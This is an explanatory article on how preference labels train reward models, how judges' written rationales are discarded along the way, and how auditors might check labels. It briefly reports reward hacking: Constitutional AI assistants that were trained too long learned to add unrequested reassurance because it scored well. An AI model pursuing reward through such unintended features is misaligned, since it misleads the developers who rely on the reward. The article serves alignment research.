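# How written reasons are lost when preference labels train a scalar reward model, and how to keep them

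## Preference labels, written reasons and reward models

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge, human or machine, preferred, sometimes with a probability attached. In the classic method, the labels first train a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The assistant then learns to write responses that score well. Many judges also write down the reason for their preference, called a rationale, but the later steps don't use it.

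*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that started the wide use of machine-made labels, gives a good example of such a reason. It comes from a worked case that the researchers wrote for their judge model to imitate. A user asks for an outline of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire, with each section numbered. One response has an unnumbered introduction, body and conclusion, and the other has five numbered sections. The reasoning given is that the two are about equal in quality and neither is harmful, but the numbered outline is the better choice because it follows the formatting instruction.

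Suppose a judge model writes exactly that. The reward model receives the prompt, the two outlines and a numeric label marking the numbered outline as the winner, but not the sentence about the formatting instruction. The label fits other reasons just as well. The winning outline is also slightly longer, skips the introduction and conclusion, and is more specific about causes, with a line on concentrated wealth and another on the shrinking tax base. The reward model may pick up on any of this, or on a mixture. The assistant then writes responses to new prompts and receives scores without reasons. The judge's rationales explain why the labels came out as they did, but they don't show whether the assistant is rewarded for the same reasons.

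### Training on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text, which is a different goal from answering helpfully or refusing a dangerous request. Most open-ended prompts have no single correct answer to train on. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who cannot write the ideal answer, or say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, may still be confident about which of two responses is better.

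Paul Christiano and colleagues built a training method on this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. People could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and the researchers excluded the pairs people declined to compare. They then fitted a reward function to the remaining judgments, treating the reward as a hidden factor that explains people's choices. The learned reward is therefore a sort of theory about why people chose as they did, but nobody can read that theory because the reward is only a number.

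For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic recipe of three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions.
2. The developer collects preference labels and trains a reward model on them.
3. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

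The language model in training is the policy, and the third step is policy optimization.

The usual reward model is a scalar one, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. (Many papers, including Anthropic's, call it a "preference model".) Developers typically build it from a language model by keeping the network that reads text and adding a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token (roughly, a word fragment) into a single value. Lambert describes reward models as compressing complex features of the data into a form that later training can use. This compression makes them practical, because a training algorithm can work to increase a number but has no comparable way to increase a paragraph. However, it also leaves the reward model with no way to output a reason.

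### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from "A beats B" to numbers, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and supposes that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's reward, the rule becomes

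$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the numbered outline, A, at 1.4 and the other outline, B, at 0.4. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The label records that A won. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, here $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the label had favored B, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss across the whole set of labels, which for this pair means widening the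 gap between the scores. It can widen the gap through any feature on which the outlines differ.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same 73%, and Zhao proves that adding a different constant for every prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 1.4 in a log therefore doesn't show whether a response was good unless it is compared with other scores on the same prompt.

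More seriously, the formula has no term for the rater's reason. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, where the winner is cautious and admits uncertainty and the loser is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. Many labels can help the reward model narrow this down, because the effects of features that often differ between winners and losers become easier to separate. Where there are few labelled pairs, or where two features nearly always occur together, the labels do not settle how much each feature mattered. The reward model still weights the features one way or another, and its score does not show this.

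### From scores to behaviour

Policy optimization does not simply chase the highest score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood after the first step. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are worth something. For a fixed prompt, Zhao derives the policy that strikes the best balance:

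$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a response $y$ is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old probabilities. The gap of 1 between the two outlines multiplies the odds of the numbered one over the other by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.25$. This result is idealized, because no developer can list every possible response and real training only approximates it by sampling. Still, it shows that a modest difference in score can change the odds greatly, and the multiplier is the same whether the gap came from obeying the user's instruction or from mentioning the tax base.

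Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it has no input for the rationale either.

### Labels from a model instead of a person

AI feedback means preference labels produced by a language model instead of a person. It appeals largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He calls training on AI feedback a default method in the field, but says that human data is still used and that companies still consider it a considerable advantage.

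Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and used a model to supply every label for harmlessness. For each comparison, they showed the model a conversation, two possible responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Together, the principles form the constitution that the method is named after.

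The researchers collected the verdicts in two ways. In the plain version, the prompt ended with "The answer is:", and they recorded the probability the judge assigned to each option as its next words. If it gave one response 80% and the other 20%, those numbers became the label, and the judge wrote no reasons. In the other version, the judge reasoned step by step in writing before it chose. That reasoning usually named the winner, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant then tended towards extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.4, no matter how strongly the judge's written reasoning favoured one response.

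The 182,831 machine-made comparisons and 135,296 human ones trained a single preference model. The rest of training ran exactly as it would have with only human labels.

According to Lambert, AI judges now more commonly write an explanation before giving a verdict, which makes them a type of generative reward model. Developers using such judges can keep far more written reasons than they could in 2022. They also have more need to read them, because Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent and biased. A tired human rater's scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a model with a quirk repeats it across the data set, and the reward model can learn the quirk as if it were the standard.

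### What Anthropic said the method would do for transparency

Bai and colleagues objected that ordinary preference training uses tens of thousands of human labels, which companies often keep private. Publishing the labels would not help much, because nobody can read and summarize that many judgments. They proposed three improvements: a short list of principles that states the training goals in plain language, written reasoning that makes decisions explicit during training, and assistants that explain why they decline a harmful request.

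Anthropic's April 2023 memo for policymakers, *Constitutional AI*, put the case more strongly. It said the method lets users and regulators "peek into the 'black box'" by making the model's objectives and reasoning explicit. It also said the method was no substitute for robust testing before deployment.

The paper's claims for its list of principles mostly hold. Anyone can read the sixteen sentences and object to one of them, and the researchers said they had chosen them in a fairly ad hoc way. But the list discloses only the judge's instructions. The judge's written reasoning records its work, and only one version of the experiment used such reasoning. Bai and colleagues also had reason to be cautious about how far such text explains its own effects. In an earlier stage of their method, a model criticized its own answers and then revised them. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated,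 but the revised answers were still generally less harmful.

The trained assistant also explained its refusals and was almost never evasive. It learned to include these explanations in its responses because responses containing them scored well. The explanations help users understand what is wrong with a request, but they are not a record of what the reward model reacted to.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that using AI to supervise AI means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making", and it offers the judge's written reasoning as the remedy. It also warns that developers who need less human feedback may deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Written reasoning helps make the judge's decision clear, but whether the reasons affect the reward depends on what the preference model keeps, and that model was trained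 to predict a probability.

Anthropic now makes a narrower public claim. *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document than the sixteen principles, says that it plays a crucial role in training and that Claude's behaviour may still not match it. The company promises to be open about mismatches and says that being transparent about its intentions matters regardless. A reader can hold the company to this claim about intentions without knowing anything about a reward model.

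### Three questions for an auditor

An audit trail for a reward is the set of stored records from which an outsider can reconstruct why a given response got a given reward. This definition adapts one from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments and requires that outsiders be able to verify a trail independently and reconstruct from it how an event came about. That standard is more useful here than the looser one from NIST, the US standards agency, whose glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of what a system did.

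The reason for a score matters because an outsider with a copy of the reward model can easily reproduce the score by feeding in the same text. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the reward is 0.42, and an audit shows that the misses were ungrounded guesses about obscure subjects. An auditor who only reran the model would get the 0.42 but not this explanation.

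An auditor may be asking any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

To decide whether a past preference label was justified, an auditor needs the prompt, both responses, the principle and the rationale. Good records help but do not settle the question. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu, 2026), a language model classifies attributes of the prompt and the responses, and fixed rules then turn those attributes into a label. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored attributes without running the model again. But if the model misclassified an attribute, the recomputed label can be reproducible and still wrong, so Lyu treats reproducibility and correctness separately.

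**What does the reward model reward?** This question concerns a trained model's behaviour over many responses. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for training models to explain reward models, includes the instruction "Explain the reward model's preference, not which response is actually better." The candidate explanations include better reasoning and better coverage, but also needless length, a confident tone and prestige language. In the Constitutional AI experiments, assistants that Bai and colleagues trained for too long began adding reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. None of the sixteen principles requires that sentence. The reassurance scored well anyway, which is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through features that its designers did not want to reward.

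**Why did this response get this score?** This question is about a single score given during policy optimization. Knowing that a reward model tends to favour lists is not enough to explain why a particular list scored 2.1, because the list may also have been accurate.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The label on the Roman outlines was justified, but a reward model could still learn from it to favour numbered lists everywhere, including in a reply to someone who has just lost a parent. Conversely, a few unjustified labels do not prove that the reward is bad, because the fitting can allow for them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward on the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

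The question about the single score is the hardest to answer from stored rationales, because they are about other responses. During policy optimization, the policy generates new responses that no judge has compared with anything, often to new prompts. Bai and colleagues reused the prompts from their earlier training stages and added 965,442 model-generated prompts, about three-quarters of the total. They collected no preference labels for the added prompts.

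## Where the written reasons drop out of the training pipeline

Constitutional AI generates written reasons at two points. Early on, a model criticizes its own answers and rewrites them. Later, a judge model may reason in writing before it picks the better of two responses. Bai and colleagues trained only on the rewritten answers and the judge's choices, leaving out the criticisms and the reasoning.

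| Step | What exists at this step | What goes into training | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism and rewriting | Prompt, first answer, principle, critique, revised answer | Prompt, revised answer | First answer, principle, critique |
| Judging without written reasoning | Prompt, two responses, principle, probability | Prompt, two responses, probability | Principle |
| Judging with written reasoning | Prompt, two responses, principle, rationale, probability | Prompt, two responses, limited probability | Principle, rationale, original probability |
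| Policy optimization | Prompt, new response, score | Prompt, new response, score | Nothing, because no judge looked at the response |

The table shows what each stage of training used. Even if Anthropic kept every critique, the reward model learned without them.

### Critiques in the supervised stage

One of the paper's sample prompts asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first answer suggests going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and batteries. The researchers then asked the model to criticize this answer, using an instruction drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The model wrote that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt.

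In the second round, the critique called the revised answer perfect, but the model still changed it slightly. In the fourth, the critique objected that the frank discussion of illegality "may be too intense for young children", and the model removed the statement that theft is illegal. The user hadn't mentioned children. One of the sixteen instructions asks whether an answer is suitable for them, and it was probably drawn at random for that round, but a reader of the final answer can't tell that this is why the statement was removed.

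The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with their revised answers. The training data contained four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about 731,000 revised answers in all, but no critiques.

They also tried asking for a revision directly, with no critique first. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that, because if a large model revises about as well without a critique, many of its critiques may have had little effect on its revisions. Some clearly did have an effect, as the one about young children shows.

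Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a public replication, discarded the critiques in the same way. The team marked the revised answer as the winner and the first answer as the loser, without using a judge. They noted that the model's self-criticism sometimes failed to spot a conflict with the principles. In those cases the label still favours the revision, and the training record omits the failed critique that would alert an auditor.

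### One principle per label

In the reinforcement stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of the 182,831 prompts. The judge compared them using one principle, drawn at random from a second list of sixteen. The reward model received the prompt, the responses and the judge's probability, but not the principle.

The principles overlap but aren't interchangeable. One asks for the more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly" response, and another for the most helpful, honest and harmless one. If a teenager asks about contraception and gets one frank answer and one vague one, the judge might pick the vague answer under the first principle and the frank answer under the second. The judge compared each pair only once, under one principle, so the data don't show which answer it would have chosen under the other fifteen.

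*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen alternatives, Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an alternative beats another one. The Borda count ignores how much better an alternative is when it wins.

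Suppose the frank answer is slightly better under fifteen of the sixteen principles and much worse under the other, and that the judge always gives a definite verdict. Over many similar pairs, the frank answer wins about 94% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 15$, or about 2.7. The gap would be the same if the sixteenth principle counted only slightly against the frank answer, or if the judge were 94% sure of the frank answer under every principle. A reward gap therefore doesn't show whether the principles conflict or the judge is just uncertain.

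Helpfulness and harmlessness create the same problem on a larger scale, since Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues experimented with an earlier Anthropic data set that mixes the two. Their model predicted a range of possible scores for each response, and the range showed where the two goals conflicted. Labels can therefore retain some sign of the missing context. An auditor can infer from a wide range that something unrecorded mattered, but still has to work out what.

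Bai and colleagues found that the reward model behaved notably more robustly when they mixed principles than when a single principle produced all the labels. They could still have recorded which principle they used for each label. Four bits can identify one of sixteen principles, so the whole record would take about 91 kilobytes. An auditor could then compare the roughly 11,400 labels made under each principle. A reward model can use this information too. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes one that reads the principle along with the responses, and its performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed the principles from training and use.

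### Limiting the judge's probabilities

The plain version of the method produced no rationales, but the judge's probabilities were still informative. They matched the judge's accuracy reasonably well, and training on them directly worked much better than first rounding them to 0 or 1.

In the version with written reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, the probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. Newer models show the same effect. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of responses and measured how widely it spread its probability over the possible verdicts. On one standard test, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They think a model loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning.

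Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities they used as training labels, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest edge. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. With the narrower range, 98% becomes 60% and 3% becomes 40%. A value of 55% would stay the same, but chain-of-thought judges rarely gave such values. Bai and colleagues could instead have sampled several chains of reasoning for each label and averaged the verdicts, as they did with five chains in a separate accuracy test.

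When a label is a probability $q$ rather than a plain win, the training loss for a pair is

$$L = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's own probability that the first response wins. The loss is lowest when $p = q$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means a reward gap of

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q = 0.6$, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. For $q = 0.99$ it would be about 4.6.

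In the Roman Empire example, the half-trained reward model scored the numbered outline 1 point higher than the other, which gave it a 73% chance of winning. Training on a plain win would widen that gap, while a clamped label of 0.6 shrinks it towards 0.41. The clamped label would have the same effect even if the judge had written that the losing response was dangerous.

Clamping helps because policy optimization amplifies gaps in reward. With the penalty constant $\beta$ at 0.25, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 5, while a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by about 96 million. This fits the researchers' observation that assistants trained on unclamped labels gave more extreme responses. However, 0.41 is only the target gap for each labeled pair. The reward model fits one scoring function to all the pairs, and it can score two responses much further apart if no label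 compares them.

Human labels also lose information about preference strength. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), more and more data sets record how strongly a person preferred a response, but methods designed for two-way choices largely ignore that information.

### How much information the labels carry

A label that can only be 0.4 or 0.6 carries at most one bit of information, so all 182,831 labels together carry at most 182,831 bits, or about 23 kilobytes.

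If we assume each rationale was 100 tokens long, the judge would have written about 18 million tokens of reasoning. The rationale for the Roman outlines is shorter, at 30 words, but written feedback in other data sets is often longer. For example, GPT-4's critiques in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large collection of AI feedback, average about 143 tokens. At four characters per token, 18 million tokens is roughly 73 megabytes. Even compressed to one bit per character, the text would take up about 9 megabytes, 400 times as much as the labels.

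This overstates the loss somewhat, because much of a rationale repeats what is in the responses, which the reward model already receives as input. But the limit on the labels still applies, however long the rationales are.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, calls preference labels the "maximal compression of verbal feedback". It argues that the ability to produce AI labels in huge numbers increasingly justifies losing the written reasons. That may be true for someone who wants a better assistant, but more labels of the same kind do little to help an auditor who needs to know why a response scored well.

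### Scores for responses that no judge compared

Earlier stages of training leave out existing reasons, but in policy optimization most of the relevant reasons never existed, because the policy writes new responses and most of the prompts have no labels. The added prompts included 491,142 attempts to provoke harmful answers and 474,300 requests for help. When a prompt does have a label, the label applies to older responses.

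The gap is smaller at the start of the run because the policy begins as the same model that wrote the responses the judge compared, so its first outputs should resemble them. The resemblance weakens as training changes the policy. Bai and colleagues suggested that future work could keep updating the reward model with AI labels for the policy's latest responses. A judge that reasons in writing would then produce more relevant rationales, but still only for the responses it compared.

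The paper also prints an answer to the grocery-store prompt from an assistant trained with chain-of-thought labels. Much like the earlier revisions, it condemns theft and suggests assistance programs, but it ends with "I'm here to support you however I can". Several of the assistant's other sample answers end in a similar way. The four revisions contain no such line, and the critiques contain no request for one. The line may have raised the reward model's score, or it may have come along with something else that did. An auditor can't tell which from the rationales for other responses.

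### Direct preference optimization

To do without a separate reward model, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a given reward and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. For a pair in which A beat B, the loss becomes

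$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose training has doubled the policy's probability of writing the numbered outline and halved its probability of writing the other response. With $\beta = 0.25$, the implied reward gap is $0.25 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.35, which gives the numbered outline a 59% chance of winning. Because the label records the numbered outline as the winner, training keeps widening the gap. The calculation uses the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not the judge's reason.

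An auditor who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can still compute the implied reward of any response, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The method is also easier to trace in one respect, because the standard version trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs and so doesn't score unlabelled responses during training. If the judge wrote a rationale for every pair and someone kept them all, an auditor could look up the reason behind each label that shaped the policy. But working out how those labels combine to produce an answer to a new prompt is as hard as before.

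The rationales often disappear before training begins. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used tool, describes a training record with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Its first example trains on a version of UltraFeedback. In the original data set, GPT-4 scored each response on several qualities and had to write a rationale for its scores. The training version reduces the scores and rationales to a chosen response and a rejected one. Another example in the manual converts a set of programming answers and deletes the ID column, which makes it harder to match a training record to its source.

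Reducing several scores to one verdict also hides a decision about which qualities matter most. *Helpful or Safe?*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a test on 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the recorded winner 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model trained to score safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. Many of the pairs probably had little to do with safety, so the safety model would agree on those about half the time by chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the labels give safety little weight than that they penalize it.

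Developers can keep the rationale in the training data. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds it to each record as a fourth item. It also adds a second term to the loss, weighted by a constant, which trains the policy to produce the rationale from the prompt and the preference.

### What survives in the label

The judge's reasoning still affects the reward, because it changes some of the verdicts that the reward model is trained on. Bai and colleagues tested judges on 438 comparisons for which the researchers had already chosen the better response, and written reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate. The assistant trained on chain-of-thought labels was also slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on plain labels.

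However, written reasoning doesn't always improve a judge. It usually helped when Wang and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two responses, and one small judge's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it. But when the models gave numerical scores and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

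An auditor needs to know when a rationale has its effect. Editing a rationale before the judge gives its verdict may flip the label, which may in turn change the reward model. Once the verdicts are in, the same training run produces the same reward model even if someone replaces all 182,831 rationales with gibberish.

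## What an audit of the labels can and cannot show about the reward

The reward model never receives the rationales, but an auditor can still use them to check the labels it is trained on. If the developer has kept the full record behind each label, a sensible audit would sample the labels, check each rationale against its principle, measure how often people agree with the verdicts, and summarize which kinds of response the labels favour across the whole data set.

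An audit can find faults in the labels, and fixing them can improve the reward model. But the audit can't show what the reward model learned, because very different reward functions can fit the same labels equally well.

### Checking individual labels

If an auditor checks 300 random labels and finds no bad ones, the share of bad labels in the whole set is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). A set of 182,831 labels, like the one in *Constitutional AI*, could still contain about 1,800 bad labels, and they could all concern the same kind of prompt. It is therefore better to sample each principle and each type of prompt separately. Lyu ran into this problem with a language model that returned a usable classification for 192 of 200 prompts, or 96%. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where the rate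 was only 64%.

For each sampled label, the auditor checks whether the rationale describes the responses correctly and whether the principle supports the verdict. The second check takes judgment, because a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh harm against other goals in a borderline case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares labelling to legal interpretation for this reason.

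*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell which labels can be decided by a list of principles. The researchers had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to response pairs from two sets of human safety labels. They called it consensus when at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and in the remaining pairs no principle favoured either response. An auditor can't call a label wrong just because the principles conflict, but can record which principle the label agrees with and check whether it is usually the same one.

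A label that goes against a consensus deserves a closer look. Human labels did so in 28.9% of the consensus cases in an older Anthropic data set and 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. The labelers weren't necessarily breaking their instructions, since neither data set came with those 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus consisted of GPT-4o's readings of the principles. An auditor who uses a model to check labels should use a different model from the one that produced them.

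Checking how often the judge agrees with people is useful, but people also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement to expect. In Lyu's study, six raters split evenly on whether a prompt was framed as a request to learn something for 20 of the 200 prompts. The auditor should also note whether the judge's errors lean one way, such as towards refusal, since only scattered errors tend to cancel out.

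### Summarizing what the data set favours

Nobody can read 100,000 labels, so researchers have built tools to summarize them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run Anthropic's method backwards and derive a list of principles from the labels:

1. A language model looks at one pair and its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. The algorithm groups similar proposals together.
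3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the algorithm counts how often the result matches the label.
5. The algorithm drops principles that rarely apply or don't help, and ranks the others.

The researchers then gave the finished list to a language model, asked it to label pairs it hadn't seen, and counted how many of its labels matched those in the data set. In one test they reversed all the labels in a human data set, so that the worse response was marked as preferred. A model with no list matched 34% of the reversed labels, and a model with the derived list matched 61%.

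Researchers can also use the same tool to look for biases. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched users' votes about 57% of the time in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. In another data set, AlpacaEval, the principle of preferring a numbered list applied to a minority of pairs and matched the label in 73% of them. They warn that different lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that a good match doesn't prove the annotators used those principles.

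Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the responses instead. They convert each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning) and subtract one embedding in each pair from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

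An audit can distinguish the preferences a data set can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels contain no information about whether people like formality. An auditor can find such gaps in the response pairs before anyone labels them.

On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting labels, so they miss about a third of the predictive signal available to a reward model. They fit people's stated reasons fairly well. For 5,000 pairs with written explanations, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

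Movva and colleagues also provide the best evidence that label audits are worthwhile. In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning responses often contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on these votes chose correctly only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels that showed the problem most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. They used the audit to find the problem and choose which labels to reverse, but they had to test the reward model itself to learn that the change had worked.

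### Labels that anyone can recompute

The strongest label audit so far uses Lyu's rule-based labels. Meta's Llama 3.3 classifies ten attributes. Six describe the prompt, including its topic, whether it asks for actionable steps, and whether it has a historical or fictional setting. The other four describe the response, including whether it refuses.

Eight handwritten rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label. Lyu calls the stored attributes, rules, verdicts and ranking a recorded derivation.

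In one example, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by attorneys. One response discusses them and the other declines. The model classified the topic as benign, so the first response counted as "helpful compliance" under one rule and the second as "unjustified refusal" under another. A critic can object separately to the topic classification, the rule or the ranking, which is much harder when a judge has written a paragraph and picked a winner.

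The method produced 465 labels from 481 pairs. All 465 were the same when recomputed, and a logic solver confirmed that the rules can never give the same response two different verdicts.

Lyu stresses that reproducible labels can still be incorrect. For example, when labeling whether a prompt asks for actionable steps, the model matched the most common human answer 76% of the time. In all 43 of its errors, it labeled the prompt as a request for steps when the most common human answer was that it wasn't.

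Under the eight rules, this kind of error can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks how soldiers in the First World War came to use poison gas. The topic is sensitive, but the question is historical and doesn't ask for a method, so the rules count a substantive answer as helpful compliance and rank it above a refusal. If the model wrongly marks the question as a request for steps, the rules count the same answer as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, so the refusal ranks higher. Lyu doesn't measure how often such errors change a label, and the human raters didn't check the attributes of the responses.

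Lyu then trained Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, on the 465 pairs in five separate runs, using direct preference optimization, which produces no separate reward model to examine. In 373 of the pairs, a helpful answer was preferred to an unjustified refusal. On average, the trained models still refused 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts. Lyu doesn't present these rates as evidence that the labels improved anything. A pattern-matching program counted the refusals, and most of the answers to the harmless prompts hit a 200-token limit, so an answer that wasn't a refusal may not have been complete or helpful.

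A second experiment kept the same pairs but changed the labels. Llama 3.3's direct verdicts reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based labels. Models trained on the direct verdicts refused 45.58% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40.47% for models trained on the rule-based labels. The two groups did not differ detectably on the toxic prompts. The labels matter, but an auditor who knew only that about a fifth of them had changed couldn't have predicted either result.

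### Three rewards that fit the same labels

Better checking could reduce incorrect attributes. It is harder to prevent a reward model from overgeneralizing from correct labels. In one data set, Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. They concluded from examples that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts, so an auditor would probably approve the labels. A reward model could still learn from them to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

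People use background knowledge to avoid this kind of mistake. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, and we don't consider that Brown comes first in the alphabet. They point out that the standard Bradley-Terry model treats all differences between two options as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

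A small calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that responses differ only in whether they are accurate and whether they use a formatted list. Let the reward be

$$r = a \cdot \text{accurate} + f \cdot \text{formatted}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. In every labelled pair, one response is accurate and formatted and the other is neither. People choose the first response 88% of the time, and their rationales all correctly say that it is more accurate.

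The reward gap in each pair is $a + f$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap of 2 into a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Any weights that add up to 2 therefore fit the labels perfectly. During policy optimization, the policy may produce one answer that is wrong but formatted and another that is right but plain, and the gap in favour of the wrong answer is then $f - a$.

| What the reward values | Weight on accuracy | Weight on formatting | Predicted chance that the labelled winner wins | Predicted chance that the wrong, formatted answer beats the right, plain one |
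|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Formatting only | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

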